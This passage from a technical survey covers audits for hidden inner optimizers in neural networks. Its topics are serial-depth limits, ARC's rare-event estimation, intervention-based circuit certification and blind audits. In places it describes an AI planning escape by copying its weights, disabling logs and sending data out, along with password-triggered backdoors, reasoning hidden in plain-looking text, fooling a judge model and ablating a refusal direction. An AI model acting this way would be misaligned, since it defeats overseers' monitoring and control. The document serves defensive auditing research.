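Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make this precise by breaking a network's computation into simple operations with at most two inputs. The computation's depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so adding eight numbers takes three steps rather than seven. The first step adds four pairs, the second adds two pairs of results, and the third adds the last two.

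A network's serial depth is the smallest depth of any reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Size is limited because a huge lookup table could reproduce almost any computation in a few steps. Finding the smallest depth is usually infeasible, but any valid circuit gives an upper bound. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the one-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

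Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different definition and give a rough formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the number of activations per token in a layer, and S is the length of the text in tokens. Both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 100 layers, 8,192 activations and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600. Doubling the length of the text adds only 100 steps, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Among open models that reason in ordinary text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000.

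An auditor can calculate such a limit from the architecture without interpreting any features. Showing that a particular task needs more steps is harder. Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarize earlier proofs that circuits whose depth stays constant, or grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, can simulate transformers with a fixed number of layers. Under widely believed conjectures, such circuits can't solve some problems that ordinary programs can solve in a reasonable time. One is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions whose outcomes are partly random.

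These results depend on unproven conjectures. They imply that a transformer of fixed depth will eventually fail at some kinds of planning as the problems grow, but not that it will fail at any particular problem size.

### Searches that are shallow or parallel

The limit applies to consecutive steps, not the total amount of work, so a network can still compare many options at the same time. Palumbo and colleagues found an example in a transformer with two blocks. It receives a logical formula with ten conditions and up to five variables, each true or false, and determines whether any assignment of values satisfies all the conditions. According to their analysis, the first block identifies the conditions, and the second evaluates the formula under different assignments. There are at most 32 assignments, so the network can check them in parallel.

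This kind of search needs width instead of depth. Every additional variable doubles the number of assignments, so 50 variables have about a quadrillion. A network of realistic size couldn't check them all this way, but it might not need to if it had a good heuristic for which ones to try.

A network can also search in fewer steps by organizing the search differently. If a maze network extends its routes by one square per layer, it can search 60 squares ahead in 60 layers. If it instead records which pairs of squares have a short route between them and joins these routes together, each round doubles the length it can cover, so six rounds are enough for routes of 64 squares. On a ten-by-ten board, it would have to record up to 10,000 pairs.

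Shallow planning occurs in real networks. Leela, which has 15 layers, represents moves several turns ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found no backward planning in rhymes, but it found both forward and backward planning in ordinary prose, and both increased with model size.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how far language models can plan in a single pass. The tests used graphs with several equally long branches from a center. The model is given all the connections in the graph and the end of one branch, and has to name the first step toward it. Since the branches look alike near the center, the model can only do better than chance by tracing the connections along a branch.

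| Model and setting | Most planning steps with above-chance results |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on one depth | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Best fine-tuned models, tested beyond their training depth | 8 |
| Fine-tuned model that writes out its reasoning | 20, the most they tried |

These numbers are far below what the architecture allows. Xu and colleagues cite work in which small transformers managed at least 15 steps after training on a mix of easy and hard problems. The models in their own study trained on problems of a single depth, and only a completely correct solution reliably earned a better score. The low numbers therefore mostly reflect how hard it is to discover a long procedure from the final answer alone.

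This is some evidence that deep hidden searches don't arise easily, but it can't support a certificate. Ordinary training data contains easy and hard versions of many problems, which is closer to the conditions under which small transformers learned to plan further ahead. Larger models also handled many more branches than the small transformer did, so searches may cover more branches as models grow, even where they don't go much deeper.

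### How written reasoning lifts the limit

Within a forward pass, information can move to a higher layer or to a later position in the text, but never back to a lower layer. But when the model writes a token and reads it back, the last layer's result returns to the first layer. At 8,600 sequential steps per pass, 10,000 written tokens allow a chain of up to 86 million steps, enough for very long searches.

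The models that wrote only dots couldn't use their tokens to carry results back to the first layer, because every token was the same. The dots allowed more parallel computation but didn't make the longest chain of steps much longer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the term opaque serial depth for the length of the longest chain of steps that doesn't pass through something a person can read. If we count each written token as readable, a standard transformer's opaque depth stays at the depth of one forward pass, no matter how much it writes. A certificate could then state that any search needing more serial steps than one pass allows must pass through the written text.

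A reader might still not notice the search. Sheffield and colleagues wanted a measure that developers can calculate before training, so under their definition the text counts as readable even if later training garbles it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that, in theory, a transformer can hide a computation in text that looks ordinary.

Other architectures can weaken the limit or remove it:

- If a model feeds its activations back into itself instead of writing words, its opaque depth grows with every repetition. With 1,000 repetitions, a depth of 8,600 becomes 8.6 million.
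- If a model can store activations in a permanent memory and work on them again later, there may be no limit at all.
- Some models produce a whole block of text and then revise it repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) finds that the opaque depth of one such model is up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding standard model if nobody can read the intermediate versions, but only 1.1 times if people can.

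An auditor therefore has to know the architecture, which companies often keep secret. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, since those may have been shallower than GPT-4. They want developers to report each model's depth, ideally as a multiple of the depth of a model whose architecture is public.

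## Estimates of rare behaviour from a network's structure

Because worst-case proofs are hard to extend to deep networks, Gross and colleagues suggested heuristic arguments about the typical case instead. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has developed such arguments since at least 2022. It aims to estimate from a network's structure how often the network would produce a catastrophic output, even if no one has ever seen it do so.

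### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes heuristic arguments, which are deductive, like proofs, but give only a best guess. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity from whatever structure people have found so far. For example, the probability that two events both happen is estimated by multiplying their separate probabilities, unless someone has shown a link between them. Anyone who later finds a link can revise the estimate.

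A small version of one of their examples, about pairs of primes, shows how revision works. Of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, 25 are prime. For how many of these numbers x are x and x + 2 both prime?

1. If the two events are independent, the answer is about 100 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25.
2. Primes above 2 are odd, and if x is odd then so is x + 2. This doubles the chance that x + 2 is prime and raises the estimate to 12.5.
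3. Independence implies that x and x + 2 both avoid multiples of 3 four-ninths of the time, but they do so only a third of the time. This lowers the estimate to 9.4.
4. Similar corrections for 5 and 7 lower it to 8.5.

The true answer is 8. The correction for odd numbers was valid, but it moved the estimate further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen sometimes with any such method.

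The only pair of primes x and x + 1 is 2 and 3, because one of the two numbers is always even. Assuming independence, however, again suggests about six pairs. Christiano and colleagues note that by the same reasoning one would assign a probability of 1 to the false claim that there are infinitely many such pairs. The probability in a heuristic argument accounts for chance but not for the risk that someone has overlooked a dependence, so it can't serve as the error level of a certificate.

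There is also no general procedure yet for turning a set of arguments into an estimate. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that such a procedure should have, one of which is that irrelevant arguments shouldn't change the estimate. They knew of no procedure with all six.

### An optimizer as an overlooked link

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example closer to AI safety. A program classifies a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Researchers would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to estimate that probability directly, but only about 3 million to estimate the three probabilities separately.

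We can extend the example by supposing that someone then finds links between the conditions:

| Known links | Estimated probability of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| When the first condition holds, the second holds half the time | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| When the first holds, the second always does and the third does half the time | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The last estimate is 500 billion times the first, although each condition is as rare as before.

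An inner optimizer could link conditions that would otherwise be independent. Suppose the conditions are that the model copies its own weights, switches off the logs, and sends data to an outside server. In most models these might be unrelated accidents, but in a model that searches for ways to escape, a single plan could lead to all three. Treating the conditions as independent therefore amounts to assuming that there is no such optimizer.

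In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC researcher Michael Winer writes that analyzing a model one neuron at a time would fail because deception depends on how the parts interact. He wants to break the model into simple pieces that can't "conspire", which requires the pieces to be independent. An auditor would have to use the network's structure to show that they are independent, and a hidden search would be a reason to doubt that they are.

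### Two substitutes for a claim of absence

ARC's approach offers two alternatives to the claim that a network contains no optimizer. The first is an estimate of the probability that the network produces a specified bad output, which ARC calls low probability estimation. This is closer to a claim about harmful behavior than about search.

The second is a warning that an output arose for an unusual reason, which ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection. Researchers would first explain why a model gets a low loss in training, then check whether the same explanation accounts for its response to a new input. For example, the explanation might be that a maze network goes left when its "left route is open" feature is active. If it goes left while that feature is inactive, something else caused the move, and the auditor should investigate even if the move looks fine.

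The approach is appealing because nobody has to specify in advance what a bad output looks like. But if the network learned to search during training, the explanation will include that search. A harmful plan from the same search might then trigger no alarm, unless the explanation also identified what the search was for. The idea is also far from a working method. Winer writes that nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is mostly "on the back burner".

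### Tests on small language models

Low probability estimation is more developed. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested it on three transformers, with one, two and four layers. It used eight types of random prompt, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, and drew each token independently. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token first.

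To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts of each type. They usually picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce a given one of these tokens.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws prompts from a different distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. A prompt that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution counts for a thousandth as much. One method picks each token separately, favoring tokens that raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk through possible prompts, changing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that together raise the score.

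The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding a prompt that triggers the event. The main version records the model's final activations on 65,536 random prompts and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to make about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. This assumes that the two parts are independent. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

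Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The average scores, where lower is better, were:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation with a bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
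| Extrapolation from recombined parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and extrapolation got worse as the models grew from one layer to four. Even the best method was imprecise. On a second measure, the random walk was typically off by a factor of about 5 on the four-layer model, compared with about 14 for a constant guess. These results also slightly overstate the methods' accuracy, because Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates using other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. An auditor would usually have no such tokens.

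When Wu and Hilton gave the recombination method many more samples, it improved but leveled off below the accuracy of importance sampling. They attribute this to the method's assumption that the two parts are independent. The parts were uncorrelated but evidently still dependent, so more samples could not fix the error.

They still see extrapolation as worth pursuing, because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event, which makes it a form of red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Anyone can easily estimate the probability of a chosen output by treating the function as random, even though nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it. Similarly, if a model misbehaved only after a secret password, importance sampling would probably miss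 it. Extrapolation could in principle detect the risk, although the methods tested are much too crude for that.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) returns to the same task with new scoring rules and a method that divides the event into stages. It estimates how often a score passes a low threshold, then how often it passes a higher one given that it passed the first, and so on. Six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance, give an overall probability of one in a million. Wu and Hilton note that an earlier method of this type, designed for image classifiers, still had to find inputs that trigger the event.

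All of this work concerns a single output token, which a developer could block. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviors people worry about probably involve long outputs or a series of actions.

### Forecasts without a mechanism

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) covers broader types of behavior, but it extrapolates from sampled queries instead of the network's structure. It uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the behavior in response to that query. This probability may be negligible for most queries, so the forecast relies on the highest values in the sample.

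For example, suppose the highest elicitation probability is one in a million among 1,000 queries, one in 100,000 among 10,000 queries, and one in 10,000 among 100,000 queries. If this trend continued, the highest among 100 million queries would be one in ten. A developer could learn from a test of only 100,000 queries that the behavior is likely to appear after release.

This is probably more useful than ARC's methods for a company about to release a model, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the network. But it assumes that queries in testing and in use follow the same trend. If a model misbehaved only in response to a password, the sampled queries might all fail to come close to triggering it, and the trend would not reflect the danger. A low forecast is therefore weak evidence against an optimizer that waits for a rare opportunity.

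### Competing with random sampling

The talk *Low probability estimation* describes how the ARC team moved to simpler networks and a more theoretical question after the 2024 experiments. The team now conjectures that knowing a network's structure should always allow an estimate at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. *Competing with sampling* calls this the matching sampling principle.

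The estimate has to be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must never assume that unseen behavior resembles behavior already seen. Suppose a program outputs 1 on all 100 inputs a researcher has checked, and a crude argument suggests that its average output is 0. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimate would count the 100 known outputs but keep 0 as the estimated average for the remaining inputs until someone found a reason why the program always outputs 1. Likewise, an auditor must not assume that a model that behaves well in tests will behave well on other inputs.

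The explanations behind these estimates are meant for an algorithm rather than a person. According to *Competing with sampling*, they could be as large as the network and just as hard to understand. An auditor might therefore get a good estimate of how often a model causes harm without learning whether it searches.

So far, the best results are for networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of layers of neurons without attention. Their algorithm starts with the averages, variances and correlations of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any samples through the network. It can also track more complicated relationships among three or four neurons at a time, and it ignores the rest.

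For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the algorithm's squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four, using the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling. The researchers also tested rare events on the four-layer networks. With the computation needed for about 5,700 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%, while sampling with the same amount of computation is less accurate than guessing zero.

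Random networks are an easier case because they have no learned structure that the algorithm could overlook. They are also very unlikely to contain an inner optimizer. ARC reports in *AlgZoo* (2026) that progress on trained networks has been much slower. *AlgZoo* studies small networks that read a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

| Network | Parameters | Estimate from structure |
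|---|---|---|
| Trained, two numbers | 10 | Much more efficient than sampling |
| Trained, three numbers | 32 | Roughly matches sampling |
| Trained, ten numbers | 432 | None that matches sampling |
| Random, four hidden layers | About 330,000 | More efficient than sampling |

In the network with 432 parameters, the researchers worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do. One, for example, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Most of the other neurons have too many connections for this kind of analysis, and the descriptions are less accurate for more complex neurons. ARC would consider an estimate that matched sampling on this network a major breakthrough, and even the Sokoban player has about 3,000 times as many parameters.

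ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its algorithms, but the contest is about random MLPs as well.

### How anyone would find the explanation

David Matolcsi worked at ARC for 15 months and explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) why he became skeptical. He later wrote that either the research direction is "fundamentally unsound" or he still misunderstood some of the basics after more than a year. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

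A central difficulty is deciding what an explanation should include. Training pushes a network to represent whatever lowers the loss, and a search for explanations could select details in a similar way. But a tendency to scheme might not affect the loss during training. The explanation would have to include it anyway, while leaving out countless other details that don't affect the loss either. It is unclear what would make a search favor the right ones.

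ARC's main proposal is to build the explanation while the network trains, recording each new piece of structure as it appears. *Competing with sampling* suggests that this should take no more computation than training, so the total computation would roughly double. Winer gives another reason to watch training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the finished code can reveal more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, no efficient inspection after training could reveal more than the network's inputs and outputs do.

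This partly answers the objection. If a search developed because it lowered the loss, a record of training should contain some trace of it. But someone still has to decide which of billions of small changes to the weights are worth recording. Winer concedes that ARC has no nontrivial example of this kind that it fully understands, and says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

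### What the estimate leaves open

Like a proof about behavior, an estimate needs a precise definition of the bad output. Wu and Hilton suggest that another model could supply one. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code has bugs. This definition is precise but may not be correct, and *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that a model smarter than its judge could find ways to fool it. If an optimizer pursued a harmful plan that the judge didn't recognize, the estimate could be accurate for the event as defined and still be useless.

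The estimate also applies only to a stated distribution of inputs. If no input is more than 1,000 times as common in use as in that distribution, the bad output can be at most 1,000 times as common too. No such limit holds when people choose inputs deliberately. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt begins with three particular tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A prompt made of random tokens has a one in 125 trillion chance of triggering the misbehaviour, but a user who types those three tokens first will trigger it every time.

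Wu and Hilton propose using a distribution wide enough that it gives some probability to every input the model might encounter. This would cover the three tokens, but the estimator would then have to distinguish a probability of one in 125 trillion from zero. They could test their methods because 4.3 billion runs were enough to measure the true probabilities. Nobody could measure one in 125 trillion that way, so an auditor would have to trust that the explanation was not missing a link.

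## What a finite number of interventions can certify

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on an explanation of a network can test claims about its mechanism directly, by changing its activations and recording what happens. A language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so any such audit covers only a sample. He et al. worked out when a finite number of tests can establish such a claim, and how many it takes. Both answers depend on how well the tests distinguish the true mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false.

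### Information distance

Suppose an auditor wants to certify that a particular set of attention heads carries a maze network's chosen path more than 90% of the time. In each trial, the auditor swaps in the heads' activations from a different maze and checks whether the network's path changes to match. The true success rate is 97%.

The hardest false alternative to rule out is a success rate of exactly 90%. A success is slightly more likely at 97% than at 90%, so each success adds ln(0.97/0.90) = 0.0749 to the evidence for the claim. Each failure subtracts 1.204, because ln(0.03/0.10) = −1.204. If the true success rate is 97%, the average trial therefore adds 0.97 × 0.0749 − 0.03 × 1.204 = 0.0365.

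This average is the information distance, D*. He and colleagues prove that an auditor who must be sure of eventually getting a certificate with error level α needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average. With an error level of 5%, ln(1/α) is about 3, so this claim needs at least 82 trials on average. If the true success rate were 91%, D* would fall to 0.00057 and the minimum would rise to about 5,200. The required number of trials grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the threshold.

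The general definition is

D*(θ) = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)) ]

- θ is the true mechanism, and θ′ is any mechanism that would make the claim false. Strictly, the minimum also covers the limits of such mechanisms.
- Each a is a test the auditor can run, and wₐ is the share of trials spent on it.
- Pₐ(θ) gives the probabilities of the test's possible results if θ is the mechanism.
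- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence that one result gives for θ over θ′.

The minimum is taken at the false alternative that is hardest to rule out, and the maximum at the mix of tests that best rules it out. The auditor doesn't need to know this mix in advance, because a procedure by He and colleagues learns it during testing and uses close to the minimum number of tests when α is very small.

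If D* is zero, then no matter how many trials we run, any valid procedure will issue the certificate with probability at most α, even if the claim is true.

### Two networks with the same behavior

He and colleagues built two small networks to show how this can happen. In the first, each of four units computes whether an odd number of the other three are on. The units make random errors and are correct between 78% and 85% of the time. The second is a chain in which each unit after the first copies the one before it with 69.7% accuracy.

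The auditor sets one unit as the input and reads an output two steps later. In the chain, the output matches the input if both copies are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.697² + 0.303², or 57.8%. In the first network, the input reaches the output through all three other units. Their starting states cancel out, so the output again matches the input 57.8% of the time.

The networks differ in integrated information, a quantity from a theory of consciousness. Roughly, it measures how much of a system's influence over its own past and next states would be lost if the system were cut into parts in the least damaging way. The value is 0.28 bits for the first network and zero for the chain. No number of these input-output tests can certify that the first network's value is above zero, because the chain would produce the same results.

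With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, recording one unit between the input and the output gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right network after about 17 trials. Recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

D* therefore depends on which tests are available. These two networks match only at a delay of two steps, so reading the output after one or three steps would also distinguish them.

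Partial access to a network's internals may not be enough either. When one of four units went unrecorded, He and colleagues found mechanisms that produced identical data but differed by up to 1.13 bits, out of a maximum of 1.21 for a four-unit system. An auditor who records a model's attention heads but not its neurons could have the same problem.

### Audits of seven language models

He and colleagues then audited seven language models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion parameters. The models had to choose the right name to complete a sentence, recall a country's capital, or answer a multiple-choice question. Each audit had five steps:

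1. A search over all attention heads proposed small sets that seemed to carry the answer.
2. A pilot experiment estimated how often swapping each set changed the answer as predicted.
3. The researchers registered claims such as "some set of at most three heads succeeds more than 90% of the time", along with a predicted cost.
4. They ran interventions on freshly drawn prompts until they had enough evidence or reached a limit.
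5. They checked the certified sets on further prompts.

The audit certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and 45,329 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the range registered in advance for 89% of the certified claims. All three failures involved a 98% threshold in the smallest model. The best sets there succeeded between 98.0% and 98.1% of the time, and 200,000 interventions were not enough to confirm such a small difference from the threshold.

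The same pattern appears in GPT-2, where the researchers had measured every relevant success rate beforehand and could simulate each audit many times. For a threshold of 90%, the results included:

| Model | Heads needed | Success rate of the best set | Median interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 small | 3 | 90.5% | 93,916 |
| Retrained with seed 49 | 2 | 90.7% | 43,756 |
| Retrained with seed 777 | 2 | 95.6% | 656 |
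| Retrained with seed 81 | 2 | 97.5% | 391 |

Researchers often skip this kind of test and just measure a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts. He et al. tried the batch measurement on claims that were false by half a percentage point. It accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

The seven models have up to 10²⁶ sets of heads in the sizes these claims cover, but the audits had to test only a few candidates. This is valid because only results collected after the search proposes a candidate count as evidence for it, which excludes earlier lucky results.

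He and colleagues also certified a claim about a safety mechanism. In five models, 120 to 200 interventions were enough to show that the model refuses fewer than 10% of harmful requests once a single direction is removed from its activations. Without that direction, the models refused at most 1.4% of 572 harmful requests, compared with 65% to 91% before.

### The cost of ruling out every set

A claim that no smaller set of heads is sufficient is universal, so the auditor has to test every smaller set. Ruling out all single heads at the 90% threshold took 672 to 2,560 interventions per model and task, and ruling out all pairs took about 110,000 to 330,000. He and colleagues certified all 118 such claims that they audited.

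This works out to about two interventions per pair, which is enough for most pairs because they never succeed. A pair that succeeds at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time, so two failures are enough to rule out a success rate that high at an error level of 5%. Pairs with success rates close to 90% need hundreds of trials.

The auditor can test each pair at the same 5% error rate, no matter how many pairs there are. If the claim that no pair reaches the threshold is false, at least one pair does reach it. To issue the certificate, the auditor would have to wrongly rule out that pair, which happens at most 5% of the time.

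In six of the 16 model-task combinations, the two kinds of claim together gave an exact answer. For example, three models from the same family all recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the one with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion needed three.

We can extrapolate to larger sets. Two of the audited models have 336 heads each. At two interventions per set, ruling out every set of a given size would take:

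| Size of set | Number of sets | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 336 | 672 |
| 2 | 56,280 | 112,560 |
| 3 | 6.3 million | 12.5 million |
| 4 | 522 million | 1 billion |
| 10 | 4.4 × 10¹⁸ | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ |

The first two rows match the lowest values that He and colleagues measured in these models. We calculated the others, which are probably too low because larger sets are more likely to come close to the threshold. The claim would also often be false, since three heads were already sufficient in several cases.

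A model with 336 heads has about 10¹⁰¹ subsets of heads. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) cites Adolfi and colleagues for the more general point that listing every possible circuit in a complex model is computationally intractable. An auditor therefore has to restrict the problem.

One option is to limit the size of the sets, as in the table. Another is to choose a small pool of heads and test every combination within it. He and colleagues did this with 14 heads of GPT-2, which gave 16,384 sets. But a certificate based on a pool doesn't cover heads outside it. Choosing the pool by testing heads one at a time is also risky, because a head may matter only in combination with others. In the original GPT-2 small, the best single head succeeded 7% of the time, while the best three together succeeded 90.5%.

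An auditor could also reduce the number of interventions by assuming that adding heads to a set never lowers its success rate. The auditor could then divide the 336 heads into 48 groups of seven and test every combination of two groups. Every pair of heads is in at least one of these 1,128 combinations, so if no combination succeeded, about 2,300 interventions would rule out all 56,280 pairs. But parts of a network can suppress one another, which would make the assumption false.

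### One variable in a listed class

Even a certificate that covered every set of heads would be far from showing that a network doesn't search. The universal claims in these audits concern one variable, the model's answer, which the researchers could easily manipulate by choosing a prompt with a different answer. A search might also use variables such as the runner-up or the score of the best option so far. To test for such a variable, an auditor would have to find inputs that differ in it and predict how the output should change, which is impossible for a variable nobody has thought of.

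Certification also requires a list of the mechanisms it covers. He et al. considered 155 candidate directions in one small model and 115 in another, all calculated from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. They certified that no candidate, when added to the activations, makes the model refuse half of a set of harmless requests. The certificate does not cover the infinitely many other possible directions.

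The claim that a network does no search rules out a set of algorithms, rather than a set of heads or directions. The first tests for search in the Sokoban network probably failed because they assumed the wrong kind of search. To calculate D* for the absence of search, an auditor would have to describe every mechanism that counts as search, including those no researcher has described.

Rare searches are harder to rule out. Suppose a network never searches, and the closest alternative is the same network with an added search that visibly changes the result on a fraction p of inputs. Each normal result then provides −ln(1 − p) units of evidence against the alternative, which is about p when p is small. The auditor therefore needs about 3/p trials, or 3 million if the search visibly changes the result on one input in a million.

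If the alternatives include networks that search arbitrarily rarely, D* is zero. No number of random trials can then certify that a network never searches, so the certificate has to state a minimum search frequency. A proof from the network's weights wouldn't have this limit, but nobody has such a proof for a language model.

### Error bars for a stated score

Auditors could instead certify an explanation's average score, such as how often it correctly predicts the effects of interventions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides valid error bars for such scores. The auditor must specify a score between 0 and 1, the distribution of inputs, and the distribution of interventions. The certified quantity is the average score over both distributions.

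Ordinary confidence intervals are valid when the researcher chooses the number of trials in advance. An auditor who checks the interval every hundred trials and stops when it looks good will be wrong more often than the stated error rate. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are wide enough to remain valid no matter how often the auditor checks.

After 2,000 trials, the simplest version still has error bars of about 7 percentage points on either side. A better version works like a series of bets against each possible value of the average. If a bettor who starts with $1 would have reached $20 by betting against a value, the auditor can reject that value at an error level of 5%. When most scores are similar, this narrows the error bars to about half a percentage point.

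Asiaee tested circuits in GPT-2 small for the task of choosing between two names. A circuit of 13 heads recovered an estimated 97.2% of the original behavior. After 102 interventions, the betting method certified that the true figure was at least 90%, and after 357 it certified at least 95%. The simpler method needed 1,875 interventions to certify 90%.

The method also lets an auditor concentrate on suspected failures without changing the claim. If the auditor tries an intervention ten times as often as the stated distribution specifies, each of its results gets a tenth of the weight. This helps to find failures faster, but certifying a good score can take more trials. In one experiment, it took roughly twice as many, 131 instead of 64.

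The stated distribution of interventions can matter more than the error bars. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, Asiaee simplified one layer by keeping only 256 of its 512 neurons, and tested the result by swapping some of the remaining neurons' activations with those from another image. The simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%. So an auditor could truthfully certify a high score by choosing mild interventions.

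Asiaee also distinguishes estimating a score from identifying the network's causal structure, and the method only does the first.

### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation could get a perfect score. Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

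A program can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it can check separately for each of the two cases in which only one input is 1. Méloux and colleagues tried just two candidate algorithms and found that both matched the same network perfectly, each in several places. Whenever they changed an intermediate value in one of the algorithms and made the corresponding change in the network, the outputs agreed.

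They also worked in the other direction, first finding parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then interpreting those parts. They found many such parts, each with several valid interpretations.

This is a serious problem for a certificate of absence, because an auditor might show that an algorithm without search matches a network perfectly when another algorithm that does search could match it equally well. The XOR result may not generalize, since XOR has only four possible inputs and so allows few tests that could separate the explanations. A language model allows many more tests, but it also has many more places where an algorithm could appear to be implemented.

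Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not always need a unique explanation. If the goal is to predict or control a network, any explanation that does this well may be enough. That seems reasonable for an auditor who wants to predict harmful outputs, but it doesn't help one who wants to know whether the network searches, because the competing explanations could differ on that point.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem gets worse with more flexible methods. To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers need a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables, and they usually allow only linear maps. The paper proves that if any map is allowed, every network can be mapped perfectly to every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs always produce different activations.

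Roughly, this is possible because, if every maze produces different activations, a complicated enough map can use them to identify the maze and look up the value that each variable in a search algorithm would have. The search algorithm would then appear to match the network, even if the network had only memorized the route.

The experiments show that this can happen in practice. Using flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues perfectly matched an algorithm for the two-name task to language models with random weights and to small trained models that couldn't do the task. The maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, so their complexity seems to contain some information about what a network has learned. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

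If an auditor allowed every map, a search algorithm could match any network that met the assumptions, so the auditor could never certify that search is absent. Allowing only linear maps avoids this, but the certificate then doesn't cover a search whose variables the network represents nonlinearly. There is growing evidence that networks represent some concepts this way. Even the linear version is hard to certify, because researchers usually look for a good map with gradient descent, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

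## Blind audits and the probability of a missed optimizer

The value of an audit that finds no inner optimizer depends on its sensitivity, the chance that it would find one that exists. The most direct way to measure sensitivity is a blind audit, in which one group of researchers plants a hidden property in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. The success rate reflects everything that can go wrong in an investigation, including looking in the wrong place or misreading a good clue.

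### Games with a hidden answer

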